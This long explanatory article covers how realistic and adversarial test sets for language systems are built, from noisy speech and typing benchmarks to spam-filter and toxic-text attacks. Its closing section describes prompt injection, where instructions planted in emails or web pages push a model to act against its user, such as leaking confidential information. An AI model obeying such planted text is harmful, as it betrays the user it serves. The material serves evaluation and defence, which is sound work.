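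The leading models scored below 10% when the exam came out, and its makers acknowledged that these low scores were partly by design. But DeepSeek-R1, which was not used to select the questions, also scored below 10%, so they were difficult for other models too. Scores then rose quickly, and in November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools.

The answer key was a bigger problem. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. It is doubtful whether oganesson is a gas or behaves like a noble one. The exam's makers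 later commissioned their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers.

The selection rule makes errors in the answer key more likely to survive. If the key is wrong, a model's correct answer will be marked wrong, and the question will look too hard for models. Reviewers could have caught these errors, but FutureHouse noted that the instructions didn't require them to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

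SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), used a less strict rule. One question, for example, asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010. At least one of four answers from OpenAI's models had to be wrong for a question to be included, so a target model could still get many of the questions right. A second person also had to find the same answer independently. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly.

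Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the items were faulty. Looking up who won an award is much easier than checking a research-level claim in chemistry, so the selection rule alone can't explain the difference in error rate from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Google researchers still found enough wrong labels and repetitive questions to publish *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on it that November.

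Neither test estimates how often a chatbot gives its users a wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy was 38.2% on questions kept because a related model had failed them, and most people ask chatbots easier questions.

### Hard for models but not for people

An adversarial test should be easier for people than for models, but its makers rarely measure whether it is. Sung, Gor and colleagues proposed a way to do so in *Is Your Benchmark Truly Adversarial?* (2025). Their measure, AdvScore, is based on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates from the same set of answers. In a common version, the probability that a candidate with ability θ answers a question correctly is

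P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones.

AdvScore fits a model of this kind to answers from both people and language models. A question raises the score if people are more likely than models to answer it correctly. Suppose people have a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and models have a 30% chance, while on another question the chances are 20% and 10%. Models usually get both wrong, but the gap is 60 points on the first and 10 on the second, so the second is mostly hard for everyone. AdvScore also accounts for how well a question distinguishes between levels of ability, and it penalises questions on which even skilled people disagree, since this suggests the questions are badly written. The penalty targets the kind of item that AFLite tended to keep.

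Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four question sets, using 9,347 human answers and the output of ten models from 2020 to 2024. Researchers can add newer models to the calculation to see when a set has stopped being adversarial, which they can't do with a fixed list of one model's failures. Sung and colleagues also used the measure to guide the writing of a new set, *AdvQA*.

AdvScore depends on which people take part. Trivia experts may easily answer a question that most users couldn't. The measure is also of little use for *Humanity's Last Exam*, because most people would fail nearly every question outside their own field. And a question that nobody would ever ask can still have a high AdvScore, since the calculation uses only who answered correctly.

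## How is a challenge set built to reflect real use?

One way to get realistic test items is to reproduce what happens to a user's request on its way to the system. For NoiseQA, Ravichander and colleagues ran ordinary questions through a speech recogniser or a translation program, or had them retyped on a keyboard, and kept every result without first checking whether a model would fail on it. Almost half of the retyped questions came out unchanged, and these rightly stayed in the set because people also type some questions correctly.

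### Building NoiseQA

All the questions come from XQuAD, a set of 1,190 SQuAD questions professionally translated into ten languages. The researchers altered only the questions, because the Wikipedia passages don't pass through a user's microphone or keyboard. They made two versions for each interface.

| Interface | Natural version | Synthetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Three people read the questions aloud, and Google's recogniser transcribes them | Google's text-to-speech program reads them, and the same recogniser transcribes them |
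| Keyboard | Three people retype the questions | A program replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, in about 25% of words |
| Translation | Google's translator turns the professional translations into English | An open-source program translates the English questions into German and back |

The typists could see the original question, so they wouldn't misspell an unfamiliar name, but they couldn't see their own typing, so they wouldn't correct it.

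The next table gives the F1 scores of four question-answering models. BiDAF-ELMo is a version of BiDAF with better word representations. The translation scores are for German.

| Model | Clean | Speech, natural | Speech, synthetic | Typing, natural | Typing, synthetic | Translation, natural | Translation, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 57.8 | 66.9 | 68.0 |
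| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 63.8 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 67.1 | 77.0 | 81.8 | 73.6 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 73.6 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 77.0 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

A developer who tested BERT only with the computer voice would have measured a loss of 7.6 points, less than half the 17.5 points BERT lost with human voices. A computer voice pronounces every word clearly. The recogniser got 17% of the computer voice's words wrong, compared with 31% of the human readers' words.

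Synthetic typing errors exaggerated the problem. BERT lost 11.0 points on questions with those errors but only 2.8 on questions that people had retyped. The main reason is probably that people made fewer errors, in only about 9% of the words.

If the program's error rate were lowered to match these typists', it would still make the wrong kinds of error. Ravichander and colleagues examined 150 real questions from Yahoo! Answers and found 124 unintended errors, 31 of which looked like typing slips. Only one of the 31 was a neighbouring-key replacement ("if" for "of"), the only type their program makes, while 19 were missing or swapped letters. The largest group of errors, 55, involved apostrophes, and the writers may not have known the rule. Having people retype correct questions would miss most of these errors too.

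### Choosing a model

BERT and RoBERTa were practically tied on clean questions, but RoBERTa scored 6.5 points higher on natural speech. Its lead on natural typing was only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance with 1,190 questions.

Ravichander and colleagues advise builders to collect natural data whenever they can. They defend synthetic sets as a substitute when choosing a model, because the synthetic and natural sets ranked the four models in the same order for all three interfaces. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on one pair of models. The two BiDAF models were far behind under all conditions, so the noisy sets added only RoBERTa's lead over BERT to the clean ranking.

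*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* gives a more recent example of noise affecting models differently. On requests to a voice assistant, Qwen2-7B-Instruct was 71.8% accurate on clean text and lost 11.7 points when a program added typing errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3 points. The study recommends Qwen2.5 for input with many typing errors. But if s is the share of requests with such errors, the expected accuracies are 71.8 − 11.7s and 62.4 − 1.3s, so Qwen2.5 is more accurate only if s is above 90%. The more robust model can therefore be the worse choice for nearly every user. The exact losses are uncertain because the experiment used a single random set of errors.

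### Finding the causes

NoiseQA keeps the clean version of every question, so developers can investigate what went wrong. Speech recognisers usually leave out punctuation, and removing only the punctuation from the clean questions lowered BERT's score by about five points. Adding a question mark to the end of each transcript raised BERT's score on natural speech by 6.5 points, to about what RoBERTa had scored without the added question marks. This simple change recovered more than a third of the points BERT had lost on natural speech.

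Other losses are harder to repair. The researchers examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly in their clean form but not after transcription. In 28%, the recogniser produced a meaningless question, and in 10% it lost a name. No reader could reliably answer such questions, so not all of the errors come from the answering model.

The choice of recogniser mattered more than the choice between BERT and RoBERTa. BERT scored 67.1 on the human recordings with Google's recogniser but 43.6 with Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that writes a placeholder for any word it doesn't know. The input language also made a large difference, with BERT scoring 80.0 on questions translated from German but 71.0 on those from Thai. Translation from Hindi sometimes reversed the roles in a question, so that "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became "Which earlier market replaced Granger's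 market?" A model that correctly answers the translated question will therefore get the original wrong.

Ravichander and colleagues tried several other repairs:

- Replacing unfamiliar words in the question with similar words from the passage raised BERT's score on natural typing from 81.8 to 82.6 but didn't help with speech. It also requires having the passage before answering, which suits questions about a manual better than web search.
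- A spellchecker raised the typing score by 1.4 points, half of what the errors had cost.
- Retraining BERT on a mixture of clean questions and synthetic transcripts raised its score on natural speech from 67.1 to 75.9 and lowered its clean score by less than a point.

The retraining result supports the use of synthetic noise better than the rankings do. The training transcripts came from a different voice program and a different recogniser, so BERT hadn't just learned the errors typical of Google's recogniser. However, Belinkov and Bisk had found that training translation systems on synthetic misspellings alone did little to help them handle natural ones, so developers can't assume that training on synthetic noise will help with real noise.

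### How realistic is NoiseQA?

NoiseQA reproduces device errors much better than it reproduces the questions people ask. Its questions come from SQuAD, and the crowdworkers who wrote them weren't trying to find anything out. Its Thai and Hindi questions are translated from the English ones, so they may not resemble what speakers of those languages would ask.

The speakers also read finished sentences aloud, so the recordings contain few of the hesitations, restarts and missing words that can occur when someone makes up a question while talking.

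There were also only three speakers, an Indian woman, a Russian woman and an Indian man, and the researchers had set the recogniser for American English. With computer voices, all four models did best on the American accent. The 17.5-point loss may therefore overstate the effect on American customers, and three people can't represent everyone else. When the researchers had four people record the same 100 questions, each model's score varied considerably between speakers.

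Finally, users adapt. Someone who sees "Santa's defense players" on the screen can repeat the question, and someone who has often been misheard may switch to short, carefully pronounced requests. Ravichander and colleagues leave this adaptation for later research. It could make the loss in real use smaller than the measured loss, though users would have to make some extra effort.

These objections limit how far the scores apply to a particular product, but comparing clean and noisy versions of the same question still shows a large loss in performance that clean SQuAD scores don't measure.

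### Ecological validity

In psychology, a finding has ecological validity if it also holds in naturally occurring situations. de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, apply this idea to systems that people operate through language, such as voice assistants. They propose an ideal procedure:

1. Find people who would benefit from doing a task by talking or writing to a machine instead of using the existing means.
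2. Record them doing the task with a simulated system. A hidden person, the "wizard", reads each request and operates the software, so that users think they are dealing with a machine.
3. Train a model on the recordings.
4. Have people from the same group use the model, and measure how satisfied they are compared with users of another interface.

Researchers need a Wizard-of-Oz simulation, in which a hidden person plays the part of the system, because a system has no users to record until someone has built it. The person stays hidden because people talk differently to machines than to other people, although de Vries and colleagues doubt that users in 2020 would still believe they were talking to a machine.

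They then describe five ways in which popular data sets depart from this ideal.

| Departure | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated language | A question that asks whether someone's sibling married one person and influenced several others | Correct sentences that are hard to understand |
| An artificial task | A game of finding an object in a picture through yes-or-no questions | Nobody needs a machine for this |
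| The wrong people | SQuAD's crowdworkers | Questions without a need for the answer |
| Scripts | A user whose script mentions a restaurant that "should serve chinese food" asks for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese" | Requests copy the script's wording |
| Single questions | Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries | No follow-up questions |

How well a challenge set reflects real use depends partly on who writes its questions. The makers of VQA, a collection of more than 750,000 questions about pictures, mentioned helping visually impaired people as a use, but they collected the questions from sighted crowdworkers, whom they told to "stump this smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, collected photos and spoken questions from blind people. Their questions were often conversational or incomplete and nearly always began with "what", and 21% required reading text in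 the picture. Many could not be answered because the photo was blurred or missed the object. Models built for VQA did poorly on the VizWiz questions, especially those that required reading text.

A challenge set should also include follow-up questions. In one study of people searching a database, 36% of questions depended on earlier parts of the conversation. A customer who has asked for the largest disk under $40,000 may continue with "The largest under $50 000?", which makes no sense on its own. Tests built from recorded conversations usually give the system the correct history before each new question. They can't show whether the system recovers from its own mistakes, because the recorded users never had to respond to those mistakes. Testing recovery requires people to use the actual system.

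The full procedure is expensive. Earlier projects that used similar procedures mostly collected tens to hundreds of requests, too few to train a neural network. De Vries and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small, realistic test sets and training on cheaper data. This is sensible because a few hundred genuine requests can reveal a large loss in accuracy.

Companies with a working product can draw test examples from their user logs, although they usually don't share these with outside researchers because of privacy and commercial value. Logs are a good record of current use, but they may understate what people would ask of a better system, because users may have stopped asking for things the current one can't do.

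### CheckList

Developers also need tests before they have logs, and they may not know what to look for in the logs they have. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called CheckList, which adapts practices from software testing. Developers fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and robustness to typing errors, and whose columns are three types of test. The table here gives examples of each type for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. Its last three columns give the percentage of failures for the commercial systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon offered in November 2019.

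| Type of test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple item with a known answer | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Invariance: a change that shouldn't affect the answer | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Directional expectation: a change that should affect the answer in a known direction | Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

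For minimum functionality tests, developers can write a template such as "I didn't love the food" with several options for each part, and a program generates every combination. A language model supplies further words. The sentences are simple because any system with the ability being tested should pass them. Many challenge sets contain only difficult items, so they can miss failures on easy ones. BERT and RoBERTa were more than 91% accurate on film-review sentences with negation in an ordinary test, but they failed simple negation templates.

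Invariance and directional tests are more useful for building a realistic set because they don't need labelled data. A tester who changes "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet doesn't have to know whether the tweet is positive, only that the system's answer should stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on real tweets to airlines, and a company could do the same with its customers' messages without paying anyone to label them. But a system can pass by being wrong both times, so these tests measure consistency, not accuracy.

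The failure rates don't measure how often customers get a wrong result. A 100% failure rate on one sentence pattern has little effect if hardly anyone writes that way. Some of the templates are odd, such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." The grid helps developers find faults, but they still need real messages to learn which faults matter most.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the method by spending about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment system. Customers had used the system for years, and the team already tested it on its own benchmarks. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. Some covered cases the researchers hadn't considered, such as the hashtag "#IHateYou" and the complaint "I wish it was good". The team found many previously unknown bugs and tested negation, for which it already had a benchmark, much more thoroughly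 than before.

In the other trial, a controlled experiment, eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, the six who received the list of abilities found 5.5, and the six who received both the list and the templates found 6.2. The templates increased the number of examples per test from 5 to 198 but added less than one bug on average, so most of the benefit came from the list. The participants rated how serious their own bugs were. Someone who hadn't taken part gave nearly identical ratings overall, but no users of such a product rated the bugs.

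### Typing and talking to language models

Hu and colleagues compare how current language models handle speech and typing. They applied 17 kinds of change to up to 200 questions from each of six tests in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. Six imitate typing slips, such as a doubled letter or a missing space. The other 11 imitate speech or the software that transcribes it. For some of these, a language model rewrote the question as a person might say it, with hesitations and false starts. For others, the model then tidied up the spoken version, as some dictation programs do. The five open models they tested have between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

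On average, the six versions based on rewritten speech reduced accuracy by 9.7% of its original value, or about six percentage points, while typing slips reduced it by 3.0%. This difference appeared only when the model had to work out an answer or write a program. On multiple-choice questions, speech and typing slips reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

Conversational phrasing lowered performance by 7.4%. Adding "um" and similar fillers to a written question lowered it by 4.4%, but removing the fillers from the conversational version didn't help, so the sentence structure must also matter. Rewriting the spoken question concisely caused the largest drop, 24.1%. That drop shrank by more than a third when the researchers counted only questions that another model classified as having kept their meaning. Some of the rewrites had therefore changed the question's meaning, which a real dictation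 program could also do.

Typing errors had little effect on accuracy until they affected about 12% of words, after which accuracy fell quickly. The people who retyped questions for NoiseQA made errors in about 9% of words, so a test with errors in every word would greatly exaggerate the loss of accuracy for typists like these. On 164 mathematics problems, replacing random letters lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 7.3 points without step-by-step reasoning and had no measurable effect with it. Conversational phrasing lowered the score by 6.4 points without reasoning and 5.5 points with it.

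Hu and colleagues used no recordings, so their "speech" has spoken phrasing but almost none of the mishearings found in NoiseQA, which lacks spoken phrasing. A realistic test for a voice assistant would need both the phrasing and the mishearings, which means recording people as they make up their own questions. Hu and colleagues also warn that their figures are not estimates of performance losses for the stronger models behind commercial assistants.

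### Typing errors in twelve languages

Typing errors depend on the keyboard, and keyboards differ between languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that adds typing errors to text based on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It picks longer words more often, places errors mostly in the middle or at the end of a word, and swaps two letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged because altering one could change the correct answer.

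The researchers then asked native speakers whether the errors looked natural, a check that many builders of synthetic tests omit. English speakers accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences from MulTypo, compared with 4.8 from a program that didn't use the keyboard layout. MulTypo did better in every language except Arabic. Some of the sentences had errors in 40% or 70% of their words, so it's not surprising that English speakers rejected a third of those from MulTypo.

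Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The table shows the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems in several languages.

| Words with errors | Keyboard ignored | Wikipedia misspellings | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

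The synthetic errors had almost the same effect as the real misspellings at a 10% error rate, but were far less harmful at 70%. Part of the difference may be because the Wikipedia collection includes some edits that replace a word with a different one. A builder could reasonably use MulTypo for light errors on this task, but the match may not hold at other error rates or on other tasks. On a test of general knowledge, the scores already differed by 5.6 points at 10%.

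The full experiment covered 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. With errors in 10% of words, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its score and the smallest lost 9.9%. The loss varied even more by language. The Gemma models did slightly better in English with errors than without, but they lost 11.9% in Russian. The Qwen models lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. A company that tested only the Gemma models in English could have concluded that typing errors were harmless. MulTypo imitates physical keyboards, so it doesn't cover phone keyboards or autocorrect, which can replace a typo with a correctly spelled but wrong word.

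### Changes in wording and format

People also phrase and format the same request differently. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight well-known benchmarks in ways that shouldn't change the answer. They added typing errors, split or merged words, paraphrased questions, put quotation marks or blank lines around them, and added details such as a persona. Three experts and a language model checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% still contained all the information needed to answer them.

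The table shows results for four of the eight main models on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of that type.

| Model | Errors in words | Added symbols or blank lines | Added details | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
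| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These drops are worst cases, like the scores that Jia and Liang calculated from the most harmful of several added sentences. The average user would see smaller drops. For instance, typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about two points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues expect that more reasoning would have helped. Both commercial models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

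A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though this includes swaps between nearly equal models. When the researchers split words, the old and new rankings still agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.9. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the order much more.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a share p of its versions. The variation due to wording is p(1 − p), which is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. If a is the overall accuracy, then

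brittleness = average of p(1 − p) / [a(1 − a)].

Brittleness was roughly half for most of the open models and at least a quarter for the commercial models. This is a share of the variation in a model's results, not of the questions. A model that correctly answers 98% of the versions of every question has a brittleness of 100%, because no question is consistently harder than another, but it is wrong only 2% of the time. A buyer would learn more from the drop in accuracy.

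The researchers also ran each version only once, so some of the apparent effect of wording may be random. Hu and colleagues measured this randomness by asking each clean question twice, with settings that should always produce the same answer. The result still changed between right and wrong for 7.5% of questions.

*Brittlebench* doesn't establish how often people make these changes. Typing errors are common. Few people put quotation marks around a whole question, though a program that passes questions to a model might. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the language more uniform and so easier for other models. To get realistic variation, a builder could ask users to make the same request in their own words.

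### Steps for building a realistic set

Together, these studies support a procedure that starts with the users. For example, a company might want to know how well its voice assistant will answer questions about its products.

1. **Define the use.** The builder lists who will ask, in which languages and through which devices, and what decision the score should inform. Choosing a supplier may require only a correct ranking, while a decision to launch requires a realistic accuracy.

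2. **Collect questions from people who want the answers.** Logs are the cheapest source. Without them, the builder can simulate the assistant and give people a goal, such as finding out whether a faulty product is under warranty, without giving them sentences to repeat. Follow-up questions should stay together with the conversation before them.

3. **Let the real device add the errors.** The builder records people speaking and uses the same recogniser as the product. Questions that come through unharmed stay in the set. Someone also writes down what each person actually said, so that developers can compare the clean and noisy versions.

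4. **Use many people and few questions from each.** Results for one speaker tend to be alike, so extra questions from the same person add less information. If n questions come from speakers who each contribute m, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same speaker, they are worth about n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent questions. With 1,200 questions and a ρ of 0.02, four speakers provide the equivalent of 172 questions, and 100 speakers the equivalent of 984. At an accuracy of 67%, the margin of error falls from about seven points to three.

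5. **Check synthetic items against natural ones.** If recordings are too expensive for some languages or accents, a program can fill the gap. The builder first compares its errors with a natural sample, looking at their number, their types and how much accuracy they cost. A version with more errors than users make can be useful too, but its results belong in a separate stress test.

6. **Decide what counts as a good response.** If the recogniser has lost the product's name, nobody can answer the question, and the assistant should ask which product the customer means. A score that accepts only the original answer would treat this the same as a confident mistake. People who know the products should therefore mark which questions are still answerable after transcription.

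7. **Report each condition separately and repeat the runs.** Separate scores for accents, languages and devices let the company combine them according to its own customers. Repeated runs show how much of a difference between two suppliers is chance.

8. **Try the assistant with real users and renew the set.** Recorded questions can't show whether customers recover from a misunderstanding or give up. Customers will also change how they speak as they learn what works, and a new recogniser will make different mistakes, so the company needs new recordings after either has changed noticeably.

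## When is trying to break a system the right test?

Trying to break a system is a realistic test when people will try to break it in use. A spammer, unlike the customer of a voice assistant, wants the system to fail, and will rewrite a message until it gets past the spam filter. Messages written to defeat the filter are therefore part of its deployment distribution, and a test without them would be as unrealistic as testing a voice assistant only on typed questions. Social networks that remove abusive posts and banks that look for fraud have the same problem.

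Attackers also change how much a weakness matters, because a rare kind of input can quickly become common when someone profits from the errors. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies messages containing a spelling that occurs in one ordinary message in a million. The fault is negligible until a spammer discovers it, and the next day it may affect millions of messages. A random sample of past messages would almost certainly miss it, so the developers have to search for it.

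Attackers can also keep trying. A trick that works only 1% of the time will probably succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts.

A single failure can also cost more than all the ordinary errors combined. Suppose a company uses an assistant to pay invoices. The assistant makes a mistake on 2% of ordinary invoices, and each mistake costs $5 to correct, or 10 cents per invoice on average. One invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, and each fraud has a 20% chance of succeeding and costing the company $50,000. Fraud then costs an average of 0.0001 × 0.2 × $50,000, or $1 per invoice, ten times as much as the ordinary mistakes. The assistant is still about 98% accurate, but the company has more to gain from looking for ways to trick it than from reducing its ordinary mistakes.

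### Who is the attacker?

These arguments support a test only if its attacks resemble what real attackers would do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that this was rarely true of research on defences, most of which concerned image recognition. Well over fifty papers used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly, as measured by a mathematical distance between the two versions. The papers presented this as a security problem but seldom discussed who would attack a real system this way.

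Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to describe the attacker by answering four questions:

- Does the attacker need one particular error, or will any error do?
- Does the attacker know how the system works inside, or only see its answers? Is the number of tries limited?
- What inputs can the attacker produce?
- Who moves first, and can each side respond to the other?

The third question separates realistic tests from unrealistic ones most clearly. The table lists the possibilities they distinguish.

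| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that wouldn't make a bystander suspicious | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards are watching |
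| Anything with a certain content | Spam, which has to deliver its advertisement |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes and found no convincing case. Someone pirating a boxing match, for example, has no need to hide changes to the video, because viewers will put up with odd cropping. The most common example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a better sign recogniser wouldn't help against either. Wind also knocks down signs, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway, and one test can cover both vandalism and wind.

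A defence can do well under artificial rules and still be easy to defeat. One system for reading handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes to the images. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the backgrounds, without trying to hide the changes, and the system misread every image, although the digits were still readable. Many defences also made more errors on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who submits ordinary images until one is misread.

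They prefer work such as an earlier spam defence, built to counter a trick that spammers were using at the time, misspelling words typical of spam. Spammers adapt to new filters, so a collection of spam gradually becomes less representative of the spam that filters need to catch.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, argues in it that a test should approximate the conditions of deployment, including how often attackers are present. Assuming that they never are is usually too optimistic, and assuming that they always are is too pessimistic. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by c points and raises it on hostile ones by g points. If q is the share of hostile inputs, the defence improves overall accuracy only if

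q > c / (c + g).

A defence that loses 3 points on ordinary inputs and gains 40 on hostile ones is therefore worthwhile if more than 7% of inputs are hostile. In a real comparison of image-recognition models, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A spam filter easily meets this condition, but a program that sorts holiday photos probably doesn't. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but losing an important email is worse than receiving an advertisement, so designers of spam filters weight the two errors differently.

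### Judging attacks on text by the harm they do

Research on text had similar problems. Many attacks replace words with near-synonyms and try to keep the change unnoticeable. Researchers often tested them on tasks that few people have a reason to attack, such as inference. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, propose starting from what attackers want. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and still insult the reader, and an insult works even if the reader notices the odd spelling. They usually learn only whether the post appeared, and are unlikely to try hundreds of versions.

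Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize whether the attack succeeds, whether the harmful meaning survives, and how many tries it takes. They give less weight to keeping changes small and grammar correct. They collected ten data sets for five tasks, including detecting spam, toxic messages and fake reviews. They also wrote a simple program, ROCKET, that imitates ordinary abusers by misspelling words and adding harmless ones.

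The table compares ROCKET with four older methods, all attacking filters based on BERT. The first three replace words, and DeepWordBug alters letters. Human judges gave the meaning scores, and a score of 2 means every message they checked kept its harmful meaning.

| Method | Toxic messages that got through (%) | Average tries per message | Meaning score for toxic messages | Spam that got through (%) |
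|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 9.9 | 107.2 | 0.94 | 0.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8 | 139.1 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| SememePSO | 66.9 | 233.1 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| DeepWordBug, strong setting | 85.4 | 21.7 | 1.03 | 0.0 |
| ROCKET | 72.4 | 18.5 | 1.98 | 1.1 |

BERT-Attack got more than half of the toxic messages past the filter, but most of those had lost their harmful meaning, so passing them was not an error. DeepWordBug had the highest success rate, but ROCKET looks more dangerous because nearly all its messages were still abusive.

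Hardly any of the spam got through. On a second spam collection, the best method succeeded 6.5% of the time. A developer who saw only the results for toxic messages would have greatly overestimated the danger to this spam filter. But the experiment tested only one model and used only the text of each email, without the subject or address. Real spammers can also spend months adapting to a filter.

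ROCKET's realism is plausible but unproven, because its rules come partly from real users' posts and partly from the researchers' intuition. ROCKET needed 18.5 tries per toxic message, so a site that suspends people after a few rejected posts would probably stop many of these attacks.

### Do the altered texts still work on people?

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) set a stricter standard. They argue that a text meant for human readers must keep its meaning and also look as if a person wrote it, because an awkwardly worded phishing email will arouse suspicion. Chen and colleagues treat natural wording as secondary, though they agree that it helps spam and fake news. The right standard depends on the attack, since a fraudster has to seem genuine but someone writing insults doesn't.

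Dyrmishi and colleagues had 378 people read short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-replacement methods. All the altered reviews had caused a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative to make a mistake. People gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The researchers conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but people also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

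For two of the automatic attack methods, people agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than a coin toss. For four others, they agreed between 84% and 88% of the time, and the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. A builder therefore has to check the output of each automatic attack rather than dismiss them all.

People also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the changed texts and 21.4% of the originals. This may overstate how suspicious they would be in daily life, such as when skimming an inbox, because the questionnaire included an explanation of computer-altered text and instructions to look for it. The study covered only English reviews of up to 50 words, where an odd word may stand out more than in a long article.

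Wang, Xu and colleagues met the same problem in 2021 when they built AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered items from five language tasks. In *Adversarial GLUE*, they report that around 90% of the automatically generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators as well. Their account of the filtering supports a lower figure. A program first removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they didn't fool all three models used for selection or because they changed too much of the text, and neither reason makes an example invalid.

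Five annotators then judged each remaining example. Between 30% and 40% of these examples were dropped because fewer than four annotators agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the agreed label differed from the original. At the middle of each range, the program removes 70 of every 100 examples and the annotators reject about 18 of the remaining 30. Without the annotators' check, a model could have lost many points for answers that a reasonable person would also give.

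The automatically altered items kept in AdvGLUE had all fooled several models, which partly explains the low scores. ELECTRA, for example, averaged 93.2 on ordinary items but 41.7 on AdvGLUE.

Convenience also affects which attacks researchers use. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences, uses two well-known attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, partly because the standard software libraries contained only attacks developed before 2021. Using the same attacks makes results comparable across papers, and people in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study usually labelled TextFooler's texts correctly. But a defence that stops these attacks may not stop the methods abusers use now.

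### Hostile instructions in documents

Language models that read email, web pages and files face another kind of hostile input. The author of a document can include instructions meant to make the model act against its user, for example by revealing confidential information. The user may only have asked for a summary. The model receives the request and the document together as text, so it can treat instructions in the document as if they came from the user.

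Any company that lets a model read documents from strangers should treat instructions planted in those documents as a normal hazard, like spam. They may be rare among the documents an employee opens in a day, but attackers choose where to put them and can send the same text to thousands of companies.

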